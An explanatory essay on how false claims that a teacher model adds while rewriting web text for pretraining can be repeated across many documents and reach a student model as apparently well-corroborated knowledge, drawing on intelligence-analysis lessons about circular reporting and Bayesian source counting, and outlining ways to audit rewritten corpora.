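# How errors added by a teacher model during corpus rewriting can reach a student model as well-supported knowledge

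## What a teacher model adds when it rewrites a corpus

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a very large collection of text called the training corpus. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text. Developers now also use one language model to rewrite web pages and train another on the result. Rewriting can tidy a messy page and put its contents into a more useful form, but it can also add claims that were never on the page, some of which are wrong.

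When a teacher model makes up a false claim while rewriting a corpus, the claim has a single origin. If the model then writes an article, a question-and-answer sheet and a tutorial on the same subject, it may repeat the claim in each of them in different words, and a reader of the three texts can't tell that it comes from one guess. Laundering is the process that hides a claim's single origin and makes it look supported by many texts. How often this happens and how it affects a model trained on those texts are partly open questions.

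### How a model learns from text

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The developer cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. After "The bridge opened in", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probabilities of all the tokens in a document, multiplied together, give the probability p(d) of the whole document d. Pretraining looks for the parameters that make this sum as large as possible:

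Σ log p(d), taken over every document d in the corpus

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, write the objective in this form and point out that it assumes each document is an independent sample from a hypothetical distribution of all documents. Two texts derived from the same original therefore add two terms to the sum, just as two unrelated texts would. The objective also has no term for truth, so a model is trained to predict fluent false sentences in the same way as true ones.

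The model that writes or rewrites the training text is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The names come from distillation, an older technique in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, but in corpus rewriting the teacher need not be the larger model. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters for students with up to 6.2 billion. They found that using teachers much larger than one billion parameters raised the student's benchmark scores little or no further. That gives developers a financial reason to choose small teachers, which tend to know fewer facts.

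One reason to rewrite a corpus is that good text is scarce. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters that select web pages for training sometimes discard 99% of what a crawler has collected, and it cites a forecast that developers will exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Training a model on the same pages again brings diminishing returns after about four passes.

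The other reason is that a model must see a fact in hundreds to thousands of different wordings to learn it, according to *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2025). Linear algebra is easy for a model to learn because the web is full of lecture notes, forum answers and code that cover the same material. A new branch of mathematics covered in only a handful of textbooks is hard to learn, and so is any fact that appears once or twice on the internet. A teacher model can supply the missing wordings by rewriting the few texts that exist.

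The practice is common. *BeyondWeb*, a research post from Datology AI, which sells data curation, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers had reported by 2025 that they used rephrased text heavily or benefited from it.

### One pipeline, step by step

In Nguyen and colleagues' REWIRE method, for example, the source documents (the original texts that the teacher receives) come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rule-based filters first remove the worst pages, and a further step removes duplicates. An ordinary pipeline would then apply a stricter filter and keep only the top 10%. REWIRE instead sends the entire pool to the teacher, to try to rescue pages from the other 90%.

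A fixed prompt presents each page to the teacher as a draft by an AI assistant. The teacher has to work out what the draft was for, think the problem through as an expert would, and then write an improved version. It should take details from the draft "whenever they are useful" and must not make the new version shorter than the old one, but the prompt includes no rule against adding new facts.

The teacher, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then writes the new text, which depends heavily on the source. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the source is machine-generated gibberish of the kind made to attract search engines, with phrases such as "insert excel into onenote" scattered among random words. The teacher turned it into a neat guide to putting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, with three numbered methods and a note that cells pasted by the first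 method arrive as a static image. Because the source supplied only the topic, every instruction came from the teacher, and the guide's accuracy depends entirely on what the teacher had learned.

The developers then filtered the rewritten texts with a small text classifier, keeping the 10% that scored highest. They had trained it on 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from synthetic instruction data and from popular posts in a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and half were random samples of the teacher's output. These examples would teach the classifier to recognise a helpful explanation, but not to notice a wrong menu item in a well-written guide. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hallucination, meaning fluent invention, and leave filters for truthfulness to future work. They report that students trained on the mixture scored higher on factuality benchmarks,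 which counts in the method's favour, but a wrong detail about an obscure subject would barely change a benchmark average.

In the last step, developers usually mix the rewritten text with natural text, because students do better on the mixture than on rewritten text alone. REWIRE's basic recipe combines equal amounts of the best raw pages and the best rewritten ones. About 82% of the selected rewrites come from pages that the ordinary filter would have discarded, so the training data contains the teacher's version of those pages but not the originals.

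*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) expresses the same sequence in symbols. A rewriting model R takes a prompt p and a source document x and returns x′ = R(p, x). The final corpus is the union of the good originals and the good rewrites. This union doesn't record which x each x′ came from, so that link is lost before training starts unless the developer stores it separately.

### From restating to elaborating

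Rewriting methods differ in how much they let the teacher add, from only restating the source text to elaborating on it with explanation, context or detail.

Web rephrasing began with methods that mostly restated the source. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) describes WRAP, in which a 7-billion-parameter teacher paraphrased short passages in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, like Wikipedia, terse and difficult, or as questions and answers. Passages were limited to 300 tokens because the teacher tended to lose information in longer ones. WRAP's designers wanted the gain to come from style alone, and said they were not relying on the teacher as a "knowledge bank" because its knowledge might be wrong. Yu and Xiong went further by training the rewriting model to stay close to the source in meaning and structure, with a reward for keeping the output within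 1.25 times the source's length.

Later rephrasing has moved away from forbidding additions. FinePhrase, the dataset that Niklaus and colleagues released in 2026, contains 486 billion tokens of web text rewritten as maths problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials. The older prompts they tested for comparison range from "Do not add or alter details" to a bare request to continue the text. FinePhrase's tutorial prompt has an instruction to preserve all essential information but none against adding more.

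In one of their samples, the teacher made four documents, one per format, from a single web page about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect who worked in Los Angeles. The maths prompt produced a short biography with no maths in it. Three of the documents say Williams joined the American Institute of Architects in 1923. Two name the comedian Ellen DeGeneres as a client, but Williams died in 1980, as one of the other documents correctly states, when DeGeneres was in her early twenties and not yet famous. The sample doesn't include the source page, so the error's origin is uncertain. The page may have listed celebrities who had since lived in Williams houses, and the teacher may have turned residents into clients, or the page itself may have been wrong. Either way, a corpus that includes these four documents has two differently worded texts, both derived from one page, that make the same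 almost certainly false claim.

Guided rewriting, as in REWIRE, gives the teacher more room to add content. Nguyen and colleagues describe the source as an initial draft and expect the teacher to "fill in the gaps", which may mean adding new knowledge. When they compared sources with rewrites, they found that the teacher had mostly paraphrased coherent pages but had generated far more of its own content when pages were short or jumbled. Even their example of a close paraphrase contains an addition. The source, a clumsy text about bloodless surgery, is about avoiding the cost of transfusions. The rewrite adds that bloodless surgery also lowers the risk of complications from transfusion, a plausible claim that the source doesn't make.

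Synthetic continued pretraining expands a small corpus instead of cleaning a big one. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, or about 350 tokens per original token. Their program, EntiGraph, first has the teacher list the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then picks two or three entities at a time and has the teacher write about how they are related. Ten entities allow 45 pairs and 120 triplets, and each entity occurs in 45 of those 165 combinations. A teacher that is mistaken about one entity can therefore repeat the mistake dozens of times. Yang and colleagues call fabrication a natural concern and respond that the teacher always works from the source document.

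Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining goes furthest from the source. Yang and colleagues search a corpus for pairs of related documents, train a model to produce one member of a pair given the other, then feed it seed documents and collect what it writes. The model gets no instructions about how to use the seed. It fills the teacher's role, though it has learned only from the corpus it is extending. One seed is a forum post on San Diego coffeehouses whose writer ranks Caffe Calabria first and complains of average baristas at Café Lestat. One of the resulting texts stays on topic and reads like a real article, but it reverses the writer's opinion, calling Café Lestat "by far" the stand-out, with amazing baristas. It also gives the number of coffee shops in the city as just under 100, almost half of them on one avenue.

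On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan for Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI (Ngo, 2025). Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (Business Today, 2025). xAI would then retrain Grok on the new version, so the teacher and student would be successive versions of one system. Musk complained that uncorrected data contain too much garbage, which has some merit as a criticism of raw web text. But when a model adds information that is missing from the source document, it has to rely on its own memory or inference.

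### Restated, derivable and added claims

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. Suppose a web page about the Marrowick Bridge contains only one fact, that the bridge opened in 1931. A teacher model rewrites the page as a short encyclopedia article and adds the sentence "The bridge was designed by the engineer Edwin Carrow." Someone else designed the bridge, and the teacher generated a plausible but wrong name.

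The claims in such an article fall into three kinds. A restated claim appears in the source document, though possibly in different words. A derivable claim isn't stated in the source but follows from it. An added claim is a factual statement that the source neither states nor implies, and it may be true, false or impossible to check.

| Sentence in the rewritten article | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
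| Traffic first crossed the bridge in 1931. | Restated |
| The bridge was more than fifty years old in 1985. | Derivable |
| It is a steel arch bridge. (Suppose that it is.) | Added, true |
| Edwin Carrow designed it. | Added, false |
| Townspeople had long wished for a crossing there. | Added, uncheckable |

Some claims are hard to classify as either derivable from the source or added by the teacher. If the source gives the date a bridge opened, "The bridge opened during the Great Depression" follows only for someone who knows when the Depression was. Whether it counts as an addition depends on how strict the judge is, so two people who audit the same corpus can get different totals without either making a mistake. They need to agree on a rule before they count.

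True additions are much of the reason for elaborating a corpus in the first place. A student can learn from them that the bridge is a steel arch, which the original page would never have taught it. But the teacher draws the false claim about Edwin Carrow from the same memory as the true one about the steel arch, and states both with the same confidence.

Some faithfulness checks also miss what a teacher adds. Yu and Xiong, for instance, take the key points of a source document and record whether the rewrite supports, omits or contradicts each one. This works well for finding what the teacher has lost. But the Marrowick article would get a perfect score, since its source has one key point and the article supports it. To find Carrow, a checker has to check each claim in the rewrite against the source.

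### The laundering thesis in three parts

Suppose twenty more texts about the bridge enter the corpus, including a list of questions and answers, a table of local landmarks and a tutorial for tour guides, and all twenty name Carrow. The developer may have used the first article as the source for the others, in which case the teacher copied the name. Or the developer may have gone back to the original page each time, as with the four documents about Williams, and the teacher may have produced Carrow repeatedly because its parameters favour that name. In both cases, the name in all twenty-one texts comes from one model's error.

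The worry about such a corpus is that false claims gain credibility. This is called laundering, but researchers already use "data laundering" for two other things. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025), in *Data Laundering*, use it for the covert transfer of knowledge about a benchmark into a student through distillation, which inflates the student's test scores. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, use it for the rewriting of protected text so that its owner cannot detect its unauthorised use in training.

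The thesis about false claims runs together three statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The student learns the added falsehood. When someone asks it who designed the Marrowick Bridge, it answers Carrow.
2. Varied repetition makes the student hold the falsehood more firmly. It gives the name with more confidence, under more phrasings of the question, and abandons it less readily when a correct source contradicts it.
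3. The student, or a person or model checking the corpus, treats the repetitions as independent support.

A student might learn the name only weakly. If a fact takes hundreds to thousands of wordings to learn, twenty-one texts may often be too few for the student to learn it at all, but a pipeline that expands its source 350-fold might well supply enough. This inference comes from how models learn true facts. It seems likely to apply to false ones too, because the training objective does not distinguish them, but only an experiment that plants false claims can confirm it.

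Frequency alone might also make a student hold the name firmly, without the student treating any of the texts as support, just as people can finish an advertising slogan they have never had reason to believe. The pretraining objective adds up documents as if they were independent when computing the training signal, but the trained student may not weigh evidence that way. To show that a student mistakes copies for independent sources, an experimenter would have to keep the number of texts fixed and vary only whether they share an origin.

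Unlike the student, someone checking the corpus has time to compare the texts side by side. But a search for the bridge's designer returns twenty-one documents that all name Carrow. The original page, if it is still in the corpus, doesn't contradict them because it names no designer.

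## Counting independent sources instead of reports

Intelligence analysts faced the problem of counting independent sources long before anyone used a language model to rewrite training text. When a claim appears in many reports, they have to work out how many people had separate knowledge of it. In circular reporting, one report arrives by several routes and an analyst mistakes it for several. Two failures to separate reports from sources helped mislead American intelligence agencies before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The fullest public accounts are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* (2005) by President George W. Bush's WMD Commission.

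### The Niger contract

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. One contained what the service called the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons. The reports were based on poorly forged documents. The WMD Commission later pointed out that the papers mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

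The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that officials repeated the claim in one paper after another. In February 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, described the sale in a paper that did not discuss whether the reporting was credible. In July the Department of Energy listed it among three signs that Iraq might be rebuilding its nuclear programme. In October the claim appeared in the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. In November a French official told the State Department that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and believed it. A count of these reports would have shown two agencies, a joint estimate and a foreign government in agreement. In March 2003 the American government learned that the French had based their first assessment on the same forged documents.

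An Italian journalist gave copies of the documents to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst was immediately suspicious, partly because of an odd-looking stamp. The CIA's analysts didn't ask for copies because they thought they already had the text word for word and that the papers wouldn't add to the story. The papers did contain little new information, but the earliest version of a claim is also the best place to test it. The International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents in February 2003 and reported in less than a month that they were forgeries. Similarly, a checker who read the original web page about the Marrowick Bridge would see that the claim about Edwin Carrow didn't come from there.

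Asking a source where it got its information doesn't always establish whether it is independent. In early February 2003 the CIA asked a foreign intelligence service, whose name is blacked out in the Senate committee's published report, to confirm that its information on a uranium deal hadn't come from another country's service. The service replied that the information was of "national origin", meaning its own. Such an answer is reliable only if the service knows what is in its own files and is willing to be frank about it.

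When President Bush mentioned African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003, he credited the British government. Two officials had discussed whether to cite the American estimate or a British paper, and both later told the Senate committee that they never discussed whether the information was credible. The British claim may not have belonged to the same chain, meaning the group of texts that descend from one original. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence concluded in 2004 that Britain had other sources and had not seen the forgeries when it made its assessment, so not every report about Niger and uranium can be treated as a copy of one forged contract.

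Some American reports were also independent of the contract. After the forgery became known, DIA officials pointed to three of them. A former prime minister of Niger had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and suspected that it wanted uranium. A Navy report placed uranium bound for Iraq in warehouses in Benin, where an inspector had seen only bales of cotton. A Somali businessman had a fax about shipping an unidentified cargo, but it did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger. These reports were weak evidence, and by June 2003 the CIA had told its director that the other reporting was not enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

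### A hundred reports from one man

The other failure involved an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball, who described truck-mounted factories for biological weapons. According to CBS News, as relayed by the National Security Archive, he was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed the results to the Americans, who had almost no direct contact with him before the war. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence branch sent out nearly a hundred reports from him.

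In the 2002 estimate, the agencies credited the story of the mobile factories to multiple sources. The WMD Commission counted four informants behind it:

| Informant | Reports on mobile factories | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Nearly 100 | The CIA judged them fabricated and recalled them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own account in October 2003 |
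| A man supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA issued a warning in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but didn't recall the report |
| A fourth source | 1 | The details remain classified, but the commission calls the source problematic |

About a hundred reports came from four people, but neither number shows that the case depended overwhelmingly on one of them, Curveball. The commission also noticed that the format of intelligence misled its readers. The president received short daily articles, and a steady run of them on one subject looked like mounting confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Analysts usually couldn't tell whether CIA reports of the same claim came from one person or several.

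An error can come back into use after it has been corrected, as happened with the third informant's report. Nobody had attached the warning about the informant to the original report, so analysts had to remember it. They began using the report again in July 2002, and it went into the October estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations the following February.

People with the same interest will often tell the same story without ever meeting, as the philosopher Aviezer Tucker points out in *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how analysts draw knowledge from human informants. Many of the less specific stories about Iraqi weapons came from opponents of Saddam Hussein, who had an obvious reason to encourage an invasion. An analyst who checked only whether they had spoken to one another might have counted them as independent. Separate runs of one teacher model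 can be mistaken for independent sources in the same way.

### Layering

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described a related fault in what it called "layering", which means building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new reporting. The committee accepted that layering is often legitimate, and objected only when analysts failed to carry the uncertainty of the earlier judgements into the later ones.

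Its main example was chemical weapons. Analysts took a particular type of tanker truck in satellite images as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. From that they concluded that Iraq had restarted production and held up to 500 tons of chemical agent, much of it added in the past year. Readers of the estimate saw the tonnage but couldn't tell how much it depended on the truck sightings. A later review of the images concluded that the activity was unrelated to chemical weapons.

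Treating earlier steps in an argument as settled can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a conclusion depends entirely on three steps, each with a 70% chance of being right if the one before it was right. The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, but an analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 70%. Tucker applies the same calculation to hearsay. If information is 50% reliable when it reaches a witness, and he preserves 90% of what he hears, what he passes on is 45% reliable.

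Layering can also carry confidence from one subject to another. One senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme. Then Curveball's fabricated reports on biological weapons pushed them back towards believing it had one, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

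Elaboration can do the same thing to a corpus. If a developer uses the teacher's article about the Marrowick Bridge as the source for an essay on Edwin Carrow's career, the teacher may write that the bridge was Carrow's only work in steel, or that it won him a commission in the next county. Neither statement repeats the first error, so a search for duplicated claims would miss them, but both depend on it. Unlike circular reporting, which adds more texts that make the same claim, layering adds new claims that depend on it. A pipeline that feeds the teacher's output back as source material can cause both.

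The teacher's errors are harder to catch because its text may never have contained a hedge. The analysts started with one, "possible indicator", which later writers dropped. When the teacher generated Carrow's name, it might have given that name a probability of 30% and divided the rest among a dozen other engineers, but the article just says that Carrow designed the bridge. Unless the developer saved the probabilities, even someone reading the first document can't see that uncertainty.

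A caveat does little good if it is far from the claim it qualifies. In the 2002 estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau called the African uranium claims "highly dubious", but an editing accident put its objection about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. A developer who cuts long documents into short passages before rewriting them could easily separate a claim from its caveat.

### Rules for grading and citing sources

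Intelligence services have rules against counting the same source twice. The best known is a two-part grade that NATO adapted from a British system, the Admiralty Code. An analyst grades the source with a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the information with a number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge. Because the two grades are separate, an analyst can record that a good source has said something unlikely, or that a bad one has said something plausible.

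Under the 2003 NATO standard that Tucker discusses, an analyst can give information the top grade of 1, "confirmed by other sources", only if they can state with certainty that it came from a different source than the existing information. Texts from one teacher therefore could not earn the Carrow claim a 1, however many there were. But an analyst can give a 2 without being able to guarantee independence, if the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the item likely enough. Someone grading the Carrow claim could point to twenty earlier texts and give it a 2, even if one teacher wrote them all. Most graded reports apparently receive a B2, which looks favourable and commits the analyst to little.

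Tucker's more basic complaint is that the system stops at two separate grades. To judge how probable a claim is, an analyst has to combine its prior plausibility with the strength of the new report, and the grading manuals include no method for this.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for finished analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain what they are uncertain about and why, and distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgements. The last requirement directly addresses layering. The equivalent for a rewritten web page would be to distinguish information from the source document from what the teacher added.

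Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so that a reader who follows the reference doesn't end up at another summary. The directive also strongly encourages, but does not require, a short statement about the sources as a group, including which of them are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". The word "meaningfully" matters because five papers that all cite one informant agree without corroborating each other. The directive has no formula for deciding how much corroboration a set of sources provides. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, which, according to the Federal News Network, also covers services that use artificial intelligence.

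### What one more report is worth

Suppose five engineers, including Carrow, built bridges in the region around Marrowick, and a reader has no reason to think any of them more likely than the others to have designed the bridge. The prior probability that Carrow designed it, meaning the probability before any report comes in, is then 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4.

Now a report names Carrow. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely such a report is if the claim is true than if it is false, and this number is the likelihood ratio:

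likelihood ratio = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The vertical bar means "given that". If sources of this kind name Carrow 80% of the time when he was the designer and 20% of the time when he wasn't, the ratio is 4. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, takes a simple form with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1/4 times 4 give even odds, so one report raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

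What happens with a second report depends on how it came about. Two reports A and B are conditionally independent if, once it is fixed whether the claim is true, learning that A names Carrow doesn't change the chance that B will:

P(A and B | claim true) = P(A | claim true) × P(B | claim true)

and likewise when the claim is false. The word "conditionally" is necessary because good sources do tend to agree, for the simple reason that they are all responding to the same facts. Independence requires that nothing else makes them agree, such as copying or a shared mistake.

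If five reports are conditionally independent, the reader can multiply their likelihood ratios. The odds become 1/4 × 4⁵, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 0.996. Suppose instead that there is one report and four exact copies. Once the first text names Carrow, each copy will name him whether or not he built anything, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The probability stays at 0.5 however many copies there are.

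A careful reader who doesn't know where the texts came from can mistake laundered copies for independent reports. That reader would put the probability that Carrow designed the bridge at 0.996, when the evidence justifies only 0.5 and the claim is false.

### Agreement shows a common origin, not which one

Twenty-one texts couldn't all contain a name as particular as Edwin Carrow by accident, and Tucker explains why. Suppose two people give the same seven-digit number, and both admit they are guessing. If nothing connects them, the chance of that is one in ten million, so something must connect them, however unreliable they are as individuals. Agreement on a yes-or-no question means much less. It takes seven independent witnesses before the chance of a unanimous yes from random guessing falls below 1%.

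Two people who give the same answer may both know a true fact, or they may both be repeating a third person's invention or a phone number from a taxi advert. Tucker therefore has the analyst ask first whether the statements have a common origin, then how the information travelled, and only then what the origin was. In the Marrowick corpus, the shared name clearly points to a common origin. Tracing it leads back to the teacher, and nothing connects the teacher's answer to the engineer who built the bridge. A reader who infers truth directly from agreement skips the tracing that would have exposed this problem.

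Tucker also objects to the definition of conditional independence. In his example, several witnesses have sworn one another to secrecy, and when one of them talks, the others feel released from the oath and talk too. Their decisions to testify depend on one another even if the claim's truth is fixed, but none has told the others what to say, so their accounts can still corroborate each other. He prefers to define independence as the absence of information passing between sources. However, the probabilities should concern what each witness says, given that the witness speaks, which mostly removes the difficulty.

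For teacher models, I would keep both tests in view — the flow of information and the correlation of errors.

Two articles from separate runs of the teacher model have passed no information to each other, so they look independent under Tucker's definition until someone traces both to the same parameters. Correlated errors are a more direct sign of dependence, because they appear whether the cause is copying, a shared source page or a gap in the teacher's knowledge.

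### The effective number of sources

Most sets of texts are neither fully independent nor exact copies. A common rule of thumb for the cases in between converts n dependent sources into an effective number, meaning the number of fully independent sources that would give as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two sources' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one village, because those people tend to resemble each other. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied it to expert opinion in 1985.

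The formula comes from averaging. If n people estimate the length of a bridge and their errors are independent, the variance of the average error (its typical squared size) is the variance of one person's error divided by n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of one person's variance. The effective number is the number of independent estimates that would reduce the variance by the same amount.

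| Correlation r | 5 texts count as | 20 texts count as | 1,000 texts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Twenty texts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 sources. The last column matters most for someone building a corpus, because the effective number of sources can't rise above 1/r, however many texts the teacher writes. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 limits it to ten. Replacing some of the texts with ones from a less correlated source helps far more than adding another thousand from the same teacher.

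The effective number is an approximation, and it is not a posterior, which is the probability of the claim after the evidence. The formula suits averages of numerical estimates, but an engineer's name isn't a number that anyone can average. Two corpora with the same correlation can also justify different conclusions. Take twenty texts that all name Carrow, with the same prior of 0.2 and the same 80% and 20% as before, and a correlation of 0.9 in both cases:

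- In the first corpus, there is a 90% chance that all twenty texts copy one original and a 10% chance that all twenty are independent. The probability that Carrow designed the bridge comes out at 0.50.
- In the second, each text separately has about a 95% chance of copying a common original and a 5% chance of reflecting its writer's own research. The probability comes out at 0.65.

The second corpus is stronger evidence because about one of the twenty writers probably did some research, and nobody disagreed. Putting 1.1 sources into Bayes' theorem would give a probability of 0.54 for both corpora. The rule is useful for spotting when a corpus has far fewer independent sources than texts, but anyone who needs a probability has to model how the texts were produced.

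### When a repeater adds something

The second corpus also illustrates the best objection to ignoring copies. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong. Goldman called such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. But if a follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right, the follower's agreement is some additional evidence.

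Other philosophers have argued that real followers are rarely so passive. David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), replied that people may show some skill in choosing whom to follow, so a large following can be evidence of a leader's reliability. Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), argued that someone who relies entirely on another person's word may still watch for signs of error and would have spoken up if they had found one. On either view, giving every repeater zero weight discards some evidence.

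A repeater who passes on true reports more often than false ones adds some evidence, but less than a new independent source. Suppose a repeater passes on a report 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the probability that the claim is true was 0.5 after the original report, the repetition raises it to 0.6, while an independent report would have raised it to 0.8. A repeater who passed on every report would leave it at 0.5.

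A teacher model can be a repeater of this kind. If a web page contains a claim that conflicts with what the teacher has learned, the teacher may correct it or leave it out. A claim that survives rewriting therefore has a little more evidence in its favour, though how much depends on the prompt. A teacher that strictly follows an instruction not to alter details will pass on true and false claims alike, so its likelihood ratio will be close to 1. More faithful rewriting can therefore add less to the credibility of the original. A developer could measure the ratio by giving the teacher pages with known true and false claims and counting how many of each survive.

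The objection is much weaker for added claims. No source page reported that Carrow designed the bridge. When the teacher rewrites its own article, any check it makes of the name relies on the same memory that produced it. If a false name seemed likely enough to write, it will probably seem likely enough to keep. A developer also can't multiply 1.5 by itself for every rewrite that keeps the claim, because the checks aren't independent. One model repeating a check with the same knowledge will tend to miss the same errors. A different model might do better, though the errors of different models are also correlated.

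Coady's point about choosing whom to follow also applies to choosing which pages to rewrite and which rewrites to keep. If a filter favoured accurate texts, passing it would be evidence that a text is accurate. But passing the classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' pipeline is mainly evidence that a text reads well.

### Twenty rewordings and twenty fresh answers

Developers can use one teacher in two ways to get twenty texts naming Carrow as the designer of the Marrowick Bridge. They can have the teacher reword one article twenty times, or they can ask it twenty times who designed the bridge, without showing it any earlier answer.

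The twenty rewordings amount to one answer. The text given to the teacher already contained the engineer's name, so its appearance in the output shows little more than the teacher's ability to copy it. If the teacher had happened to write a different name in the first article, all twenty rewordings would probably have contained that name instead.

Fresh answers do contain information, but it is about the teacher. If it names Carrow four times and gives sixteen other names, it is guessing, and a developer would be wise to remove the claim. If it names Carrow nineteen times, it has a strong preference for him. (This works only if the developer lets the model choose its words partly at random. A model set to pick the most probable token every time will give essentially the same answer twenty times, however unsure it is.)

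A strong preference may well be evidence of truth, and a developer can find out by checking the teacher against reliable records. Suppose that on other small bridges, when the teacher gives one name at least nineteen times out of twenty, the name is right 60% of the time. The developer should then put the probability for Carrow at around 0.6. Asking another thousand times would measure the teacher's preference more exactly but would not change the 60%. The answers are independent given the teacher's parameters, but that does not make them independent given the truth about the bridge, because if the teacher learned the wrong name from its training text, it will give that name consistently.

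Many corpora fall between these two cases. The four documents about Paul Revere Williams came from separate requests that all included the same web page, so the developer can't tell from the count whether a shared error came from the page or the teacher. The developer can check the page for the claim, then ask the teacher about it several times without the page. If the claim is absent from the page and the teacher's answers vary, it was probably a guess. If the answers agree, the developer still needs a source other than the teacher to check them.

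## Measuring how much the teacher added and how much of it is false

A developer can trace one suspicious name by hand, but a large rewritten corpus may contain hundreds of millions of added claims. Nobody can check them all, so the developer has to check a random sample carefully and estimate the rest from it. This takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of source documents, each with its rewrite.
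2. Split each rewrite into single claims.
3. Test each claim against the source document.
4. Test the unsupported claims against outside evidence.

Step 3 gives the share of claims that the teacher added, and step 4 gives the share of those additions that are false.

### Drawing the sample and splitting it

A developer who didn't store the link between each rewrite and its source has to rebuild it or do without step 3. The sample should come from the texts that the student will train on, after all filtering, because a filter can raise or lower the error rate. If the pipeline makes several texts from each page, it is better to draw pages at random and check every text made from them, since that also reveals errors that recur within a chain.

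Most sentences contain more than one claim. In "Designed by Edwin Carrow, the steel arch bridge opened in 1931", only the year comes from the source. The teacher added the designer and the type of bridge, and one of these is true and the other false. A checker that gives the whole sentence one verdict will call it unsupported, and the developer will record one addition instead of two. Splitting the sentence into claims avoids this, but each claim has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "He designed it" without knowing what "he" and "it" refer to, so whoever splits the text has to replace the pronouns with names.

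Language models now do much of this work. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) uses four published programs that split a text into claims and look for evidence. In one of them, SAFE, a model makes each claim self-contained, runs up to five rounds of Google searches, and decides whether the results support the claim, contradict it or are irrelevant.

### Faithfulness to the source and truth

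A claim can match its source and still be false, or go beyond its source and be true. Suppose that the page about the Marrowick Bridge had also given the wrong length:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| In the source | The bridge opened in 1931. | The bridge is 900 metres long. |
| Added by the teacher | It is a steel arch. | Edwin Carrow designed it. |

Checking a claim against the source shows which row of this table it belongs in, and checking it against outside evidence shows which column. A developer who checks only against the source will reject the steel arch along with Carrow and miss the wrong length. Checking only against outside evidence will catch both errors but won't show which of them the teacher made. The developer needs to know which, because the remedy for the wrong length is better source pages, while the remedy for Carrow is a stricter prompt or a better teacher.

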